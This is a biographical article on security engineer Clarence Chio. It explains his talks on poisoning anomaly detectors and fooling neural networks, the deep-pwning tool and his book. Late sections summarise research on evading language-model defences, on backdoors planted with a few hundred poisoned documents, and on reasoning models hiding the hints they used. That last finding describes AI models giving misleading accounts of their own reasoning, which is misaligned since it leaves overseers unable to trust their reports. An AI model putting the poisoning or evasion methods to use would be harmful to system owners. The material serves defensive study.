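# Clarence Chio: work on machine learning, security and financial crime

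## Who is Clarence Chio, and how did the career unfold?

Clarence Chio is a software engineer and entrepreneur who works on machine learning in computer security. He is co-founder and chief executive of Coverbase, which sells AI software that checks the security and compliance of a business's suppliers. Before that he co-founded Unit21, whose software helps financial firms catch fraud and money laundering. He wrote *Machine Learning and Security* (O'Reilly, 2018) with David Freeman and teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2015 and 2016 he spoke at a series of hacker conferences on how attackers can fool machine learning systems.

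RSA Conference's undated *Clarence Chio* page still lists him as chief technology officer of Unit21, but he has since become chief executive of Coverbase. TechSpective (2026) published an interview with him in that role on 10 March 2026, and Risk Management Show (2026) followed nine days later. He also introduced himself that way in Third Party Threat Hunters' *Beyond Questionnaires* (2026), a podcast episode from the days after an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July.

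Much of what is known about Chio's career comes from speaker bios on pages like RSA Conference's. Conferences usually print the bio a speaker sends in, so these are probably Chio's own statements put into the third person, and several are nearly identical. He also recalls his career in two podcast interviews, recorded roughly ten years after the events. There is less outside evidence, and most of it is conference programmes.

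### Stanford and Shape Security

Chio earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, specialising in data mining and artificial intelligence. He finished both within four years, according to the *Clarence Chio* page of the security conference Hack In The Box. On Rui's podcast, Floating Questions, he said he got into Stanford only because he played the trumpet in a youth orchestra and had a strong arts application.

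None of the bios gives a graduation year. The earliest dated bio accompanied *Making & Breaking Machine Learning Anomaly Detectors in Real Life*, a talk Chio gave at BSides Las Vegas on 4 August 2015. It describes him as a recent graduate who works at Shape Security and also travels the United States as a community speaker for Intel on hardware hacking and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection). O’Reilly's *Clarence Chio* page also lists work as a security consultant for Oracle, the database company, but gives no dates. Chio calls Shape his first job, so the Oracle work may have been a student placement or a side contract.

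Chio found Shape at a career fair for start-ups. The company had raised a second large round of investment, had no public product, and would not tell him what it was building until he signed a non-disclosure agreement. This fascinated him, and he stayed for about four years. He had left by May 2018, when a conference bio listed Shape as a former employer, so he probably started around 2014.

Shape sold websites protection against automated attacks. Chio describes one such attack, credential stuffing, at length. Thieves break into one site and sell the stolen usernames and passwords for pennies. The buyer's software then tries each pair on the login pages of banks, airlines and shops. Many people reuse their passwords, so many of the logins succeed, and the buyer steals air miles or gift card balances. A single attempt can look like a customer logging in, so a defender needs data on many attempts.

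Chio worked on the systems that analysed this data. On Floating Questions he explains one of the older tricks of bot detection. When a browser requests a page, it sends lines called headers, and each version of Safari or Firefox sends them in its own order. One header identifies the browser. If it names Safari but the headers are not in Safari's order, the sender may well be a script posing as a browser. Defenders later used much finer signals, down to the tiny manufacturing defects that distinguish one computer's graphics chip from another's. A colleague at Shape described the problem to Chio as a balance between diversity of signal and stability of signal. The signals have to differ enough between visitors to tell them apart, but stay the same across one visitor's requests.

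Chio recalls fighting attackers in real time. Shape would deploy a defence on an airline's site, and the attackers would change their tools to get round it. Occasionally they left messages for Shape's engineers, in various languages, inside their requests to the site. He credits these fights with drawing him into the field. F5, a networking company, later bought Shape.

### The meetup and the conference circuit

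While at Shape, Chio started a San Francisco Bay Area meetup called "Data Mining for Cyber Security". By his account, it was partly a pretext for learning how large companies protected themselves, which they rarely discussed. He approached the people who ran security, fraud and abuse teams at Facebook, Netflix and Google and offered each an audience of about 200. The group met every month or two and grew to around 2,500 members. His bios call it the largest gathering of security data scientists in the Bay Area, but no outside count confirms this. He had assumed that the big companies were far ahead, but came away thinking that "everyone's still trying to figure things out". He also met Freeman, his future co-author, through this work.

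A colleague at Chio's first job went to security conferences around the world. Chio started travelling too after he learned that organisers who accepted a talk would pay for the speaker's flights and hotel. In the Third Party Threat Hunters interview, he calls this the main reason he got into security. That seems slightly at odds with the story about the attackers at Shape, though both can be true.

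HITB's page lists where he spoke on machine learning and security in 2015 and 2016:

- in the United States, DEF CON 24, BSides Las Vegas, BSides NYC, GrrCon in Michigan and QCon San Francisco
- elsewhere, GeekPwn in Shanghai, PHDays in Moscow, Code Blue in Tokyo, SecTor in Toronto, Hack in Paris and DeepSec in Vienna

That makes eleven events in seven countries. The figure in later bios is "more than a dozen countries", which is plausible if it includes later trips. In 2026 Chio put the total at over 200 conferences in more than 50 countries, and said he had kept up the travelling for "a couple of years". Taken literally, this is about two conferences a week on top of a full-time job. The figure in the bios is safer, because he may have been counting events he only attended, covering a longer period, or rounding up in conversation.

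He found the Russian events the most memorable. He remembers a regional DEF CON gathering in an abandoned warehouse near the Kremlin, where he talked, despite a language barrier, with people he suspected of working for the attacking side. He thought they were technically very strong.

The bios from this period differ on which book he was writing. HITB's page lists *Machine Learning and Security*, which O'Reilly published in 2018. The *Clarence Chio* page from TROOPERS, a German security conference, has nearly identical text but lists "Machine Learning Systems Under the Hood", for Apress/Springer. Later bios omit that title. Perhaps the project changed publisher and scope, or perhaps he replaced one book with another; Chio does not explain it in either interview.

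### The AI Village

DEF CON is a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, and its "villages" are areas where volunteers run talks and workshops on one subject. DEF CON announced the AI Village as a place to teach attendees how to attack and defend systems that use machine learning, from malware detectors to the image recognition in self-driving cars. RSA Conference's page lists Chio as the village's "Founder and Co-Chair". Rui introduced him on Floating Questions as a co-founder, and he did not correct the description.

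AI Village's own leadership page instead names Sven Cattell, a mathematician turned data scientist, as the person who founded it in 2018 and "has been running it ever since". The page lists Emanuel Gawrieh of Google as the current co-chair and does not mention Chio. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, likewise calls the village Cattell's "brainchild".

Chio was certainly involved with the AI Village early. A village programme for a DEF CON event in Beijing lists him as teaching a two-hour workshop on attacking machine-learning systems. The programme gives no year, but it lists 12 May as a Saturday and describes his book as new. Both details fit 2018, about three months before the village's first summer in Las Vegas. His bio in that programme credits him with the Bay Area meetup but does not mention founding the village. The AI Village (2018) programme for Las Vegas does not list him as a speaker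 either, but this is weak evidence because organisers often don't speak.

The claim that Chio was *the* founder therefore looks wrong, or at least badly overstated. It is quite possible that Chio helped start the village, and also that Chio once co-chaired it, because the current leadership page lists only the people who run it today. A committee list from 2018 or 2019 would settle the question. Chio's more recent bios, such as Shared Assessments' *Clarence Chio* page, don't mention the village.

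### From Unit21 to Coverbase

Chio co-founded Unit21 in 2018 and became its chief technology officer. According to his profile on The Org, a company directory, he has taught at Berkeley since March 2019 and has been at Coverbase since December 2023.

No source gives the date Chio left Unit21. He still held his post there on 18 August 2022, when The Tech Trek released the podcast episode *Being a cofounder and an engineering leader at the same time*. The latest likely date is less certain. The Org lists him as joining Coverbase in December 2023, but Torre's *Kao Zc* page, a profile of Coverbase's other co-founder, dates the company to August 2023 and marks the jobs it lists as 0% verified. Chio most likely left Unit21 between late 2022 and the end of 2023, but this is an inference, since founders sometimes work at two companies at once.

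Chio plays down the change of direction. He told Rui that the companies have been "a lot more pragmatic" than the conference research. He chose fraud and then supplier management partly because most people find them boring, and he thinks neglected areas like these offer the most opportunity for interesting work.

### The ideas behind the work

A **classifier** is a model trained on labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. To catch phishing, for instance, engineers collect web addresses that people have already marked as fraudulent or legitimate, and training finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. At the AI Village in 2018, Ivan Torroledo of the security firm Cyxtera cited 98.7% accuracy for systems that detect phishing addresses.

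Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no labelled attacks. Pranshu Bajpai described a system at Michigan State University that covered 300,000 devices. It forecast how many events per second each type of device should produce and alerted staff when the real count differed greatly from the forecast. Unusual activity is not always malicious, though, and Bajpai listed a football game among the possible causes of an alert.

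A **false positive** is a harmless event that the system flags, and a **false negative** is a harmful event that it misses. At a login page, the first locks out a customer and the second lets in a thief. Engineers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other, but even a low error rate matters when traffic is heavy. Bin Zhao and Jin Yang of the Chinese retailer JD.com, who also appeared on the Beijing programme, reported a false-positive rate below 0.5% for a system that stops fraudulent orders. At a rate of 0.5%, a shop with a million honest orders a day would wrongly stop 5,000. Bajpai called his own rate of about one false alarm a week, against one real detection a day, manageable.

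All of this assumes that the data doesn't change. **Adversarial machine learning** is the study of attacks on the learning system itself and how to defend against them. Chio's Beijing workshop covered two main attacks, under the names "model poisoning" and "adversarial generation".

**Poisoning** corrupts the data a model learns from. Chio's 2015 talk in Las Vegas covered this weakness in intrusion detectors that keep retraining on recent network traffic, which can include traffic sent by an attacker. **Evasion** alters an input, such as a piece of malware or a web address, until the trained model misclassifies it. Li Chen of Intel Labs tried both attacks against detectors for ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files for money) with a tool called RD-Fool. Torroledo's team studied evasion by imitating two real phishing attackers. They trained a program on the patterns that had worked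 for each attacker and used it to generate new addresses. The share of effective addresses rose from 0.69% to 20.9% for one attacker and from 4.91% to 36.28% for the other.

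## How did Chio show that machine-learning systems can be fooled?

Chio gave two talks on how machine-learning systems can be fooled. In the first, which he gave at PHDays, BSides Las Vegas and Code Blue in 2015, he explained how an attacker can poison an anomaly detector. In the second, at DEF CON in August 2016, he covered evasion. Academic researchers had already published the main attacks in both talks. Chio explained them to hackers and security engineers, ran his own simulation for the first talk and released a software tool with the second.

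### How a detector learns normal traffic

In his abstract for the PHDays talk, *Detecting Network Intrusions With Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Chio (2015) promised to dissect "model poisoning" and examine proposals for preventing it. His main example was a detector built on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that describes data by the few directions in which it varies most. The attack on this detector comes from Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), researchers at Berkeley and Intel, who tested the attack in *ANTIDOTE* on traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network that connected American universities.

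The Abilene data gives the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 readings a week. Each reading is a list of 54 numbers, which tend to move together. Many links are busy on weekdays and quiet at weekends, and one large stream of data adds traffic to every link on its route. As a result, most of the variation can be captured by four directions, which are fixed patterns of change across the links, such as one group of links rising together while the rest stay flat.

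The detector subtracts the average reading from each new one and splits what remains into two parts:

new reading − average reading = normal part + residual

The normal part is what the four directions account for, and the residual is the rest. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, adds traffic only to the links between where it enters and leaves the network. This doesn't fit the usual patterns, so the residual is large. On clean data, the detector missed only 3.67% of the simulated attacks.

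### Chaff and the boiling frog

Traffic patterns change, so operators have to retrain the detector, and the study assumed they did so every week. Retraining gives an attacker a chance to influence the detector through the new data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that attackers in general can rarely access an existing training database but can often supply new data for it. On a backbone network, an attacker who controls a router or some customers' machines can send **chaff**, harmless-looking extra traffic, along the route that the later flood will take.

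The volume of the chaff has to vary, because PCA is based on variation in traffic and a constant extra load would raise the average without creating a new direction. In the most practical scheme, the attacker watches one link and adds chaff only when traffic there is above average, adding more the higher it is. Traffic on the chosen route then swings more widely, and at the next retraining one of PCA's directions shifts towards that route. Most of the later flood then counts as normal, so the residual stays small.

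With this scheme, chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. An attacker who could see the whole network, including its future traffic, reached 38% with the same increase. Nobody has that knowledge in practice, but the researchers included the case to find the method's limits. Giving the detector more directions doesn't help, as the same group had reported a year earlier in a two-page summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008).

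An attacker can do better by spreading the chaff over several weeks. The researchers called this the "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. Before each retraining, the operator throws out the readings that the detector flagged, so a sudden burst of chaff loses part of its effect. Smaller amounts stay below the threshold and enter the training data. They widen what the detector counts as normal, which lets slightly more chaff through the following week.

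A simplified example shows the mechanism, using invented numbers rather than figures from Chio's slides. Suppose a detector has 100 readings spread evenly from 8 to 12, with a mean of 10, and sets its alarm 10 above the mean, at 20. An attack at 22 would trigger it. The attacker first injects 50 readings of 19, all just under the limit. The new mean is (100 × 10 + 50 × 19) / 150 = 13, so the alarm moves to 23 and an attack at 22 goes undetected.

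If the attacker had started with 50 readings of 22, the detector would have flagged all of them and the operator would have left them out of the next training round. After the training round that included readings of 19, the detector accepts readings of 22. If the operator then retrains on 100 ordinary readings and 50 readings of 22, the mean rises to 14 and the alarm threshold to 24.

In the *ANTIDOTE* tests, an attacker who wanted to evade detection half the time had to raise traffic by about 18% in a single week. Growth of 5% a week reached the same evasion rate in three weeks, and growth of 15% a week raised the rate above 70%. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to almost 16%, so the attacker saves little traffic overall, but no single week stands out. In the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the traffic the attacker added.

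The boiling-frog figures come from synthetic traffic, though, which is a weakness. The researchers used it because the real Abilene traffic changed so much between weeks that PCA often worked badly even without an attacker. They argued that synthetic, stable traffic should be easy for the detector. That is reasonable, but PCA's poor performance on the real traffic also suggests that this detector was easier to fool than one an operator would rely on.

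### Medians instead of means

The defence Chio presented comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data can't move far. The simplest such estimate is the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. In the example above, the 50 injected readings lift the mean from 10 to 13 but move the median only from 10 to about 11. The threshold for an alarm set 10 above the median rises from 20 to about 21, so the attack at 22 still triggers it.

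PCA also needs a measure of spread, usually the standard deviation. This squares each reading's distance from the centre, so distant readings distort it, as they do the mean. The robust alternative is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their median. In the example, the injected readings raise the standard deviation from about 1.2 to 4.3, but the median absolute deviation only from about 1 to 2. Robust PCA searches for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest. The *ANTIDOTE* detector combines robust PCA with an alarm threshold that allows for more extreme residuals than a bell curve does.

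The median also fails once an attacker supplies more than half of the readings, because the attacker can then set it to any value.

In Chio's simulation, robust PCA was much harder to evade than ordinary PCA, but the advantage shrank when the chaff was added gradually. With 50% chaff in one training period, the attack evaded ordinary PCA about 76% of the time and robust PCA about 14% of the time. When he spread the chaff over ten periods, the figures rose to about 87% and 38%.

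It is hard to put much weight on Chio's exact percentages, because he says in the slides only that he used "some real data", without naming the network or the source. His results point in the same direction as the Berkeley work but differ in size. In the Berkeley tests of single-week poisoning, robust PCA roughly halved evasion, a much smaller improvement than Chio's. Against slow poisoning it did better than in his results, with evasion still below 20% after ten weeks at growth of 1% or 2% a week. With faster growth, evasion eventually fell, because the detector began to identify and reject the chaff. A chaff level of 50% is also high, since Rubinstein and colleagues warned that even 30% would probably give the attacker away.

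### Machine Duping 101

In the second talk, Chio turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Its abstract, DEF CON's *Machine Duping 101* (2016), describes plans for an hour of basic theory and a demonstration of an attack on an image recognition system. In a later version at DeepSec, Chio planned to attack speech recognition and phishing detection as well (Chio, *Machine Duping*, 2016).

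A change too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another, partly because many tiny shifts in the input can add up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If it has 100 inputs and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, an attacker can shift each input by 0.05, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift raises the score by only 0.005, but together they raise it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, one or more for every pixel, so each change can be far smaller.

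Neural networks are not linear, but for small changes they often behave almost as if they were. Chio presented three published ways to find the right changes:

- Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest overall change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. This works well but is slow.
- Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated which way each pixel should move to increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same small amount. This takes one step, much as in the linear example.
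- Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ranked the pixels by their influence on the answer and changed only the most influential, but by a large amount.

All three methods need access to the network's internals, which a company would normally keep secret. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same job. This property is called **transferability**. Models trained on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between classes, so they make many of the same mistakes.

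An attacker can exploit this by sending inputs to the target, recording its answers and training a private substitute model to imitate them. Inputs that fool the substitute then have a good chance of fooling the target. Chio's DeepSec abstract cites a paper in which Papernot and colleagues did this to a commercial image recognition service, which misclassified 84% of the altered images. Hiding the model is therefore not enough to protect it, and unusual patterns of queries may be a defender's only early warning.

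### The deep-pwning tool

With the DEF CON talk, Chio released deep-pwning, which he called "Metasploit for machine learning". Metasploit is a popular toolkit of known software attacks that security testers can try on their own systems, and Chio wanted the same for machine-learning models. In the project text, quoted in the blog post *Metasploit for Machine Learning*, he argues that engineers should measure both a model's accuracy and how easily an attacker can manipulate it. He also admits that the tool was nowhere near mature and invites others to extend it.

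Few people seem to have taken up deep-pwning. Chio created the project in June 2016, about six weeks before the talk, and it was last changed in March 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *deep-pwning* page. By October 2024 it had 558 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. CleverHans, a library of similar age and purpose, has 6,354 stars and eight releases, according to ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page. Stars measure attention rather than use, but a gap of more than ten to one probably reflects a difference in use too. Deep-pwning did reach some security engineers. Tsukerman (2019), in *Deep-pwning*, gave it its own section in a book on machine learning for security.

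### Can a motivated attacker bypass any system?

In the project text, Chio also makes his boldest claim, that a determined attacker with enough time and knowledge of the target can get past "any machine learning system". He insists that this is no exaggeration, though in his DEF CON abstract he refers more cautiously to "most deep learning systems". The stronger claim is almost impossible to refute, because one can always say that a failed attacker needed more time. It is more useful to ask how much time and knowledge an attack takes.

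The research available to Chio mostly supported him on evasion. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence. They also described search methods that work against a broad family of classifiers, including some PCA detectors. An attacker can find a nearly ideal evasion by probing the classifier with test inputs, without learning how it works internally. The number of probes grows only moderately with the number of features. But Huang and colleagues thought real attacks would be harder than the theory suggests. A spammer has to send actual emails rather than lists of numbers, and a filter that tracks hundreds of thousands of words might require more probes than the spammer could practically send.

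Defenders can make poisoning much harder. If a detector based on a mean keeps all its past data, the number of readings an attacker must inject grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the mean, but the detector also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Huang and colleagues describe another successful defence, for the open-source spam filter SpamBayes. Their attack emails contained huge numbers of ordinary words, so that the filter would start blocking real mail. To counter this, they trained the filter with and without each new message and discarded any message that made it noticeably worse. This caught every dictionary-style attack email, but it requires a set of labelled emails to test against, and a traffic detector like the one at Abilene has no labels.

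Chio recommended two defences against evasion. The first was distillation, in which engineers train a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. That summer, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reported attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

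The second was adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. It has held up better than most alternatives, but it takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kinds of changes included in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network this way to classify small photographs. It was right about 87% of the time on unaltered images and 46% of the time under a strong attack, which is far better than an undefended network but still too unreliable for protecting a bank.

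Chio's claim has one exception. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2019) built a classifier for which they could show mathematically, with very high confidence, that no change below a fixed, small size would produce a wrong answer on 49% of the test photographs. More time or information would not help an attacker who stayed within that limit, although a larger change might. The claim is therefore a sensible assumption when designing a system, but it is too strong as a statement about every system.

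Chio also complained that engineers often overlook these attacks, and a little recent evidence supports this. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security, but not clearly with one in machine learning. Twelve people are too few to settle the question, and both results were close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Security experience narrowly met it (p = 0.035), and work experience in machine learning narrowly missed it (p = 0.056).

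### Poisoning and evasion in 2025 and 2026

Much of this research has moved to language models, where evasion often means wording a request or a document so that the model ignores its restrictions. Defenders still tend to test their ideas against attacks that are too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks specifically against 12 recent defences. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. Distillation had failed in much the same way in 2016.

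Poisoning has become a bigger concern because language models learn from vast amounts of public text that anyone can add to. A common goal is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In Chio's example, success depends on the attacker's share of the data, but these attacks still worked when that share became tiny.

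In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned lists of numbers meant to make it answer in German. The model never did so when trained on those lists alone. Poisoned data of this kind took effect once they mixed in clean examples that had the same task and format but lacked the trigger. The effect was strongest with a moderate share of poisoned data and nearly vanished when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

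They propose that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the odd behaviour to the task as a whole rather than to the trigger, because it has no clean examples for contrast. This is awkward for defenders, since adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, even though it would have weakened the chaff in the Abilene detector's training data.

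## What do Chio's book and teaching say machine learning can do for security?

In *Machine Learning and Security*, Chio and Freeman present machine learning as a good way to find patterns in large amounts of data, but not as a solution to every security problem. They favour it for spam and malware. For other problems, they would sometimes accept less accuracy to get a simple rule that people can understand.

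The book began in late 2016, when an O'Reilly acquisitions editor invited Chio to propose one on AI and security. Chio wanted a co-author he trusted and immediately thought of David Freeman, then head of anti-abuse at LinkedIn, the two recalled in a joint interview, South Park Commons' *Protecting systems with data and algorithms*. Freeman has a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and did postdoctoral research in cryptography at Stanford and CWI, a Dutch research institute. He had moved to Facebook by May 2018, according to his biography in USENIX's *ScAINet '18 Program* (2018).

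Chio and Freeman had found almost nothing in print on machine learning for security and had heard a lot of hype about it in conversation, so they set out to write as sceptical data scientists. They met every two weeks in a café in Mountain View and did most of the writing in shared online documents. They finished the manuscript twelve months after the proposal, and O'Reilly released the book in February 2018.

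### Three spam filters

In the opening chapter, *Why Machine Learning and Security?*, Chio and Freeman build three spam filters, each better than the last. They use a public collection of 75,419 emails that one server received over three months in 2007. Each filter learns from 70% of the emails and then classifies the rest.

The simplest filter blocks any email with a word that appeared in the training spam but never in the legitimate mail. It classified 68.7% of the test emails correctly, but blocking everything would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of them were spam. (The chapter gives the share of spam as one third, but its results show almost two thirds.) The filter missed 44% of the spam because spammers mostly use the same words as everyone else.

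The next filter compares each email with known spam and blocks it if the two share more than half of their combined vocabulary. This catches bulk mailings in which the spammer has changed a few words. Accuracy rose to 88.6%, and the share of legitimate emails blocked fell from nearly 10% to under 2%. Chio and Freeman think a large email provider would do better, since it sees many more copies of each mailing than one company does.

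The best result, 95.6% accuracy, came from a Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail. If "lottery" is 20 times as common in spam and "meeting" is 10 times as common in legitimate mail, an email with both words gets a factor of 20 × 1/10 = 2 in favour of spam. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, although words like "lottery" and "winner" tend to appear together. Chio and Freeman don't break this result down into false positives and false negatives, and they admit in a footnote that accuracy alone is a crude measure.

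### From malware to fake accounts

A classifier suits spam because spam emails resemble one another more than legitimate emails do. Most network traffic, by contrast, follows strict protocols, so normal activity is easier to describe and anomaly detection is more attractive. The speed of detection also matters. In *Anomaly Detection*, Chio and Freeman write that defenders take tens of days on average to notice a breach, while the intruder usually does the damage within a few days.

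They also give a hospital example where a fixed rule would be too rigid. Nurses usually open one patient's record at a time, while doctors often compare many. A ban on nurses searching across patients would block the rare search that a nurse needs. An anomaly detector can instead learn the habits of each role and react only to unusual behaviour.

Antivirus software traditionally compares new programs with the signatures of known malware, and malware authors get round this by changing their code. In *Malware Analysis*, Chio and Freeman recommend a classifier because it can score how similar two programs are, even if they don't match exactly. But they spend most of the chapter on choosing the features for it to compare, such as the permissions an Android app requests. They liken this to sorting songs by genre, where a classifier learns little from the raw bits of a recording and much more from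 its tempo and key. Finding similarly useful features in a program takes someone who knows malware well.

*Network Traffic Analysis* applies several methods to the same network attack data, including some that use labelled examples and some that don't. For readers who want to skip the mathematics, *Classifying and Clustering* recommends starting with a few standard methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and k-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups.

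Attackers can also abuse a website without breaking into it, for example by opening fake accounts. In *Protecting the Consumer Web*, Chio and Freeman point out that any site under attack receives far more legitimate traffic than malicious traffic, so its defenders have plenty of data on normal behaviour. They suggest anomaly detection where labelled attacks are scarce, classifiers where there are enough labels, and clustering to find abuse that comes in groups. Clustering can pick out 500 fake accounts with similar names opened in the same hour, even if each account looks ordinary by itself.

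This chapter is close to Freeman's work at LinkedIn. In a 2018 talk, he warned that fighting abuse was "anything but a textbook process". One of his worries was that retraining a model on new data may let an old attack back in, because once a filter blocks an attack, the attackers give up and examples of it disappear from the data.

The last two chapters cover what happens after a model is deployed. In the first, on production systems, Chio and Freeman discuss bad labels, slow responses and what a system should do when part of it fails. The second covers poisoning and evasion, the subjects of Chio's conference talks.

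### Five obstacles

In his 2015 talk on anomaly detectors, Chio listed five ways in which security differs from other uses of machine learning:

- errors are costly
- training data is scarce
- alerts are hard to interpret
- detectors are difficult to evaluate
- opponents adapt

The first four come from Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why network operators rarely used the many machine-learning intrusion detectors researchers had built. The remaining obstacle in the paper was the huge variety of normal network traffic. Sommer and Paxson also discussed adaptive opponents, but thought most networks had more pressing problems, because attacking the learning itself takes time and skill. Chio, who had fought such opponents at Shape, gave them more weight.

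The cost of errors is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alarms: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

share of alarms that are real: 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

At five minutes each, the false alarms would take more than 800 hours to check. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% without missing any more attacks. On Chio and Freeman's test emails, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real, because most of those emails are spam. So success against spam is a poor guide to how well machine learning will find rare intrusions.

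Because attacks are rare, training data is also scarce, and companies seldom share the records they have. Alerts are hard to interpret because an anomaly detector flags unusual activity without showing whether it is harmful or what to do about it. The lack of data also makes evaluation difficult.

Criminals keep changing their methods because attacks can be profitable. Chio and Freeman put the price of installing ransomware on a thousand computers in a rich region at about $180. If 10% of the victims pay a $50 ransom, the criminals take in $5,000. Even if only 1% paid, the ransoms would cover the cost of installation.

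### The case for rules

In 2015, Chio proposed using machine learning to find the right features and thresholds, then running static rules based on them. Suppose a model shows that failed logins per minute best separate bots from customers, with a cut-off around 20. An engineer can then write a rule that blocks any address after 20 failed logins in a minute. An analyst can see at once why the rule blocked someone. Attackers also can't use chaff to gradually shift the threshold, at least until someone retrains the model and updates the rule. But an attacker who discovers the limit can avoid being blocked by stopping at 19 failed logins a minute.

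Similarly, Chio and Freeman argued in the South Park Commons interview that a company might reasonably choose rules over machine learning to detect spam, even if the rules perform worse, because their results are much easier to explain. They said that people who promote machine learning should also be its "biggest skeptics".

Spam is an odd example, though, because in their own test the word list, the closest thing to a set of rules, was 27 percentage points less accurate than Naive Bayes. They also complain in the book that such lists need constant updating. The argument is stronger when someone has to justify each decision, such as when a bank freezes a customer's account.

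### How well does this hold up?

Outside research strongly supports Chio on data and evaluation. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes, in full or in part. In 90% of the papers the data did not properly represent the real problem, and in 73% the model had learned from information it would not have in practice. More than half used unsuitable performance measures, tested only in the laboratory or took too little account of attackers.

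An experiment with Android malware shows how such mistakes inflate results. Arp and colleagues trained a detector called Drebin on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, it caught only 84.6%. One of the features it had relied on most was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malware by ten to one.

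The 30 papers were not a random sample, and the count of mistakes doesn't measure how much each mistake distorted a paper's results. But all 49 of the papers' authors who answered a survey agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems.

To test a Naive Bayes spam filter, Chio and Freeman split the emails at random, so the filter learned from some emails that arrived later than those it had to classify. A real filter can't learn from future spam, so the 95.6% result is probably a little too high.

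None of this proves that rules work better than machine learning. Arp and colleagues recommend comparing every new model with simpler models and with methods that don't use machine learning. In one of their comparisons, a simple linear classifier, which is also a learned model, beat a neural network at finding vulnerable code.

Companies have also found ways to use machine learning despite the false alarms. Bayan Bruss of the bank Capital One described a system that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious, about 95% of which are harmless marketing. He said it cut analysts' work by over 75%. That is the bank's own figure, but it is plausible because employees have already filtered the mail, so about one report in twenty is a real attack, compared with one event in a thousand in the calculation above.

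A mixture of machine learning and rules seems better than either alone. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, hardening antivirus software that uses machine learning against deception makes it worse at detecting new malware. One remedy is to add tools that don't use machine learning. *Displacing big data*, a Cambridge study of how online crime and its prevention evolved together, also stresses the practical limits of machine learning against people who adapt.

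Language models have weakened part of the case for rules because they can read an email or an alert and explain their verdict in ordinary sentences, but the explanation may not be the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These were exam questions rather than security alerts, and newer models may disclose their reasons more often. But an engineer can check the reason for a rule's verdict by reading the rule, which still matters when a customer or a regulator asks for that reason.

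### What has aged

The book's treatment of deep learning is its most dated part. In 2018, Chio and Freeman wrote that networks which learn their own features had "not yet seen wide use in practice", and they left the details to other books. Such networks are now widely used. Their advice on features has lasted better, at least for malware. When Robert Joyce and colleagues (2025) released *EMBER2024*, a collection covering more than 3.2 million files, they still trained their benchmark classifiers, built from decision trees, on features designed by experts.

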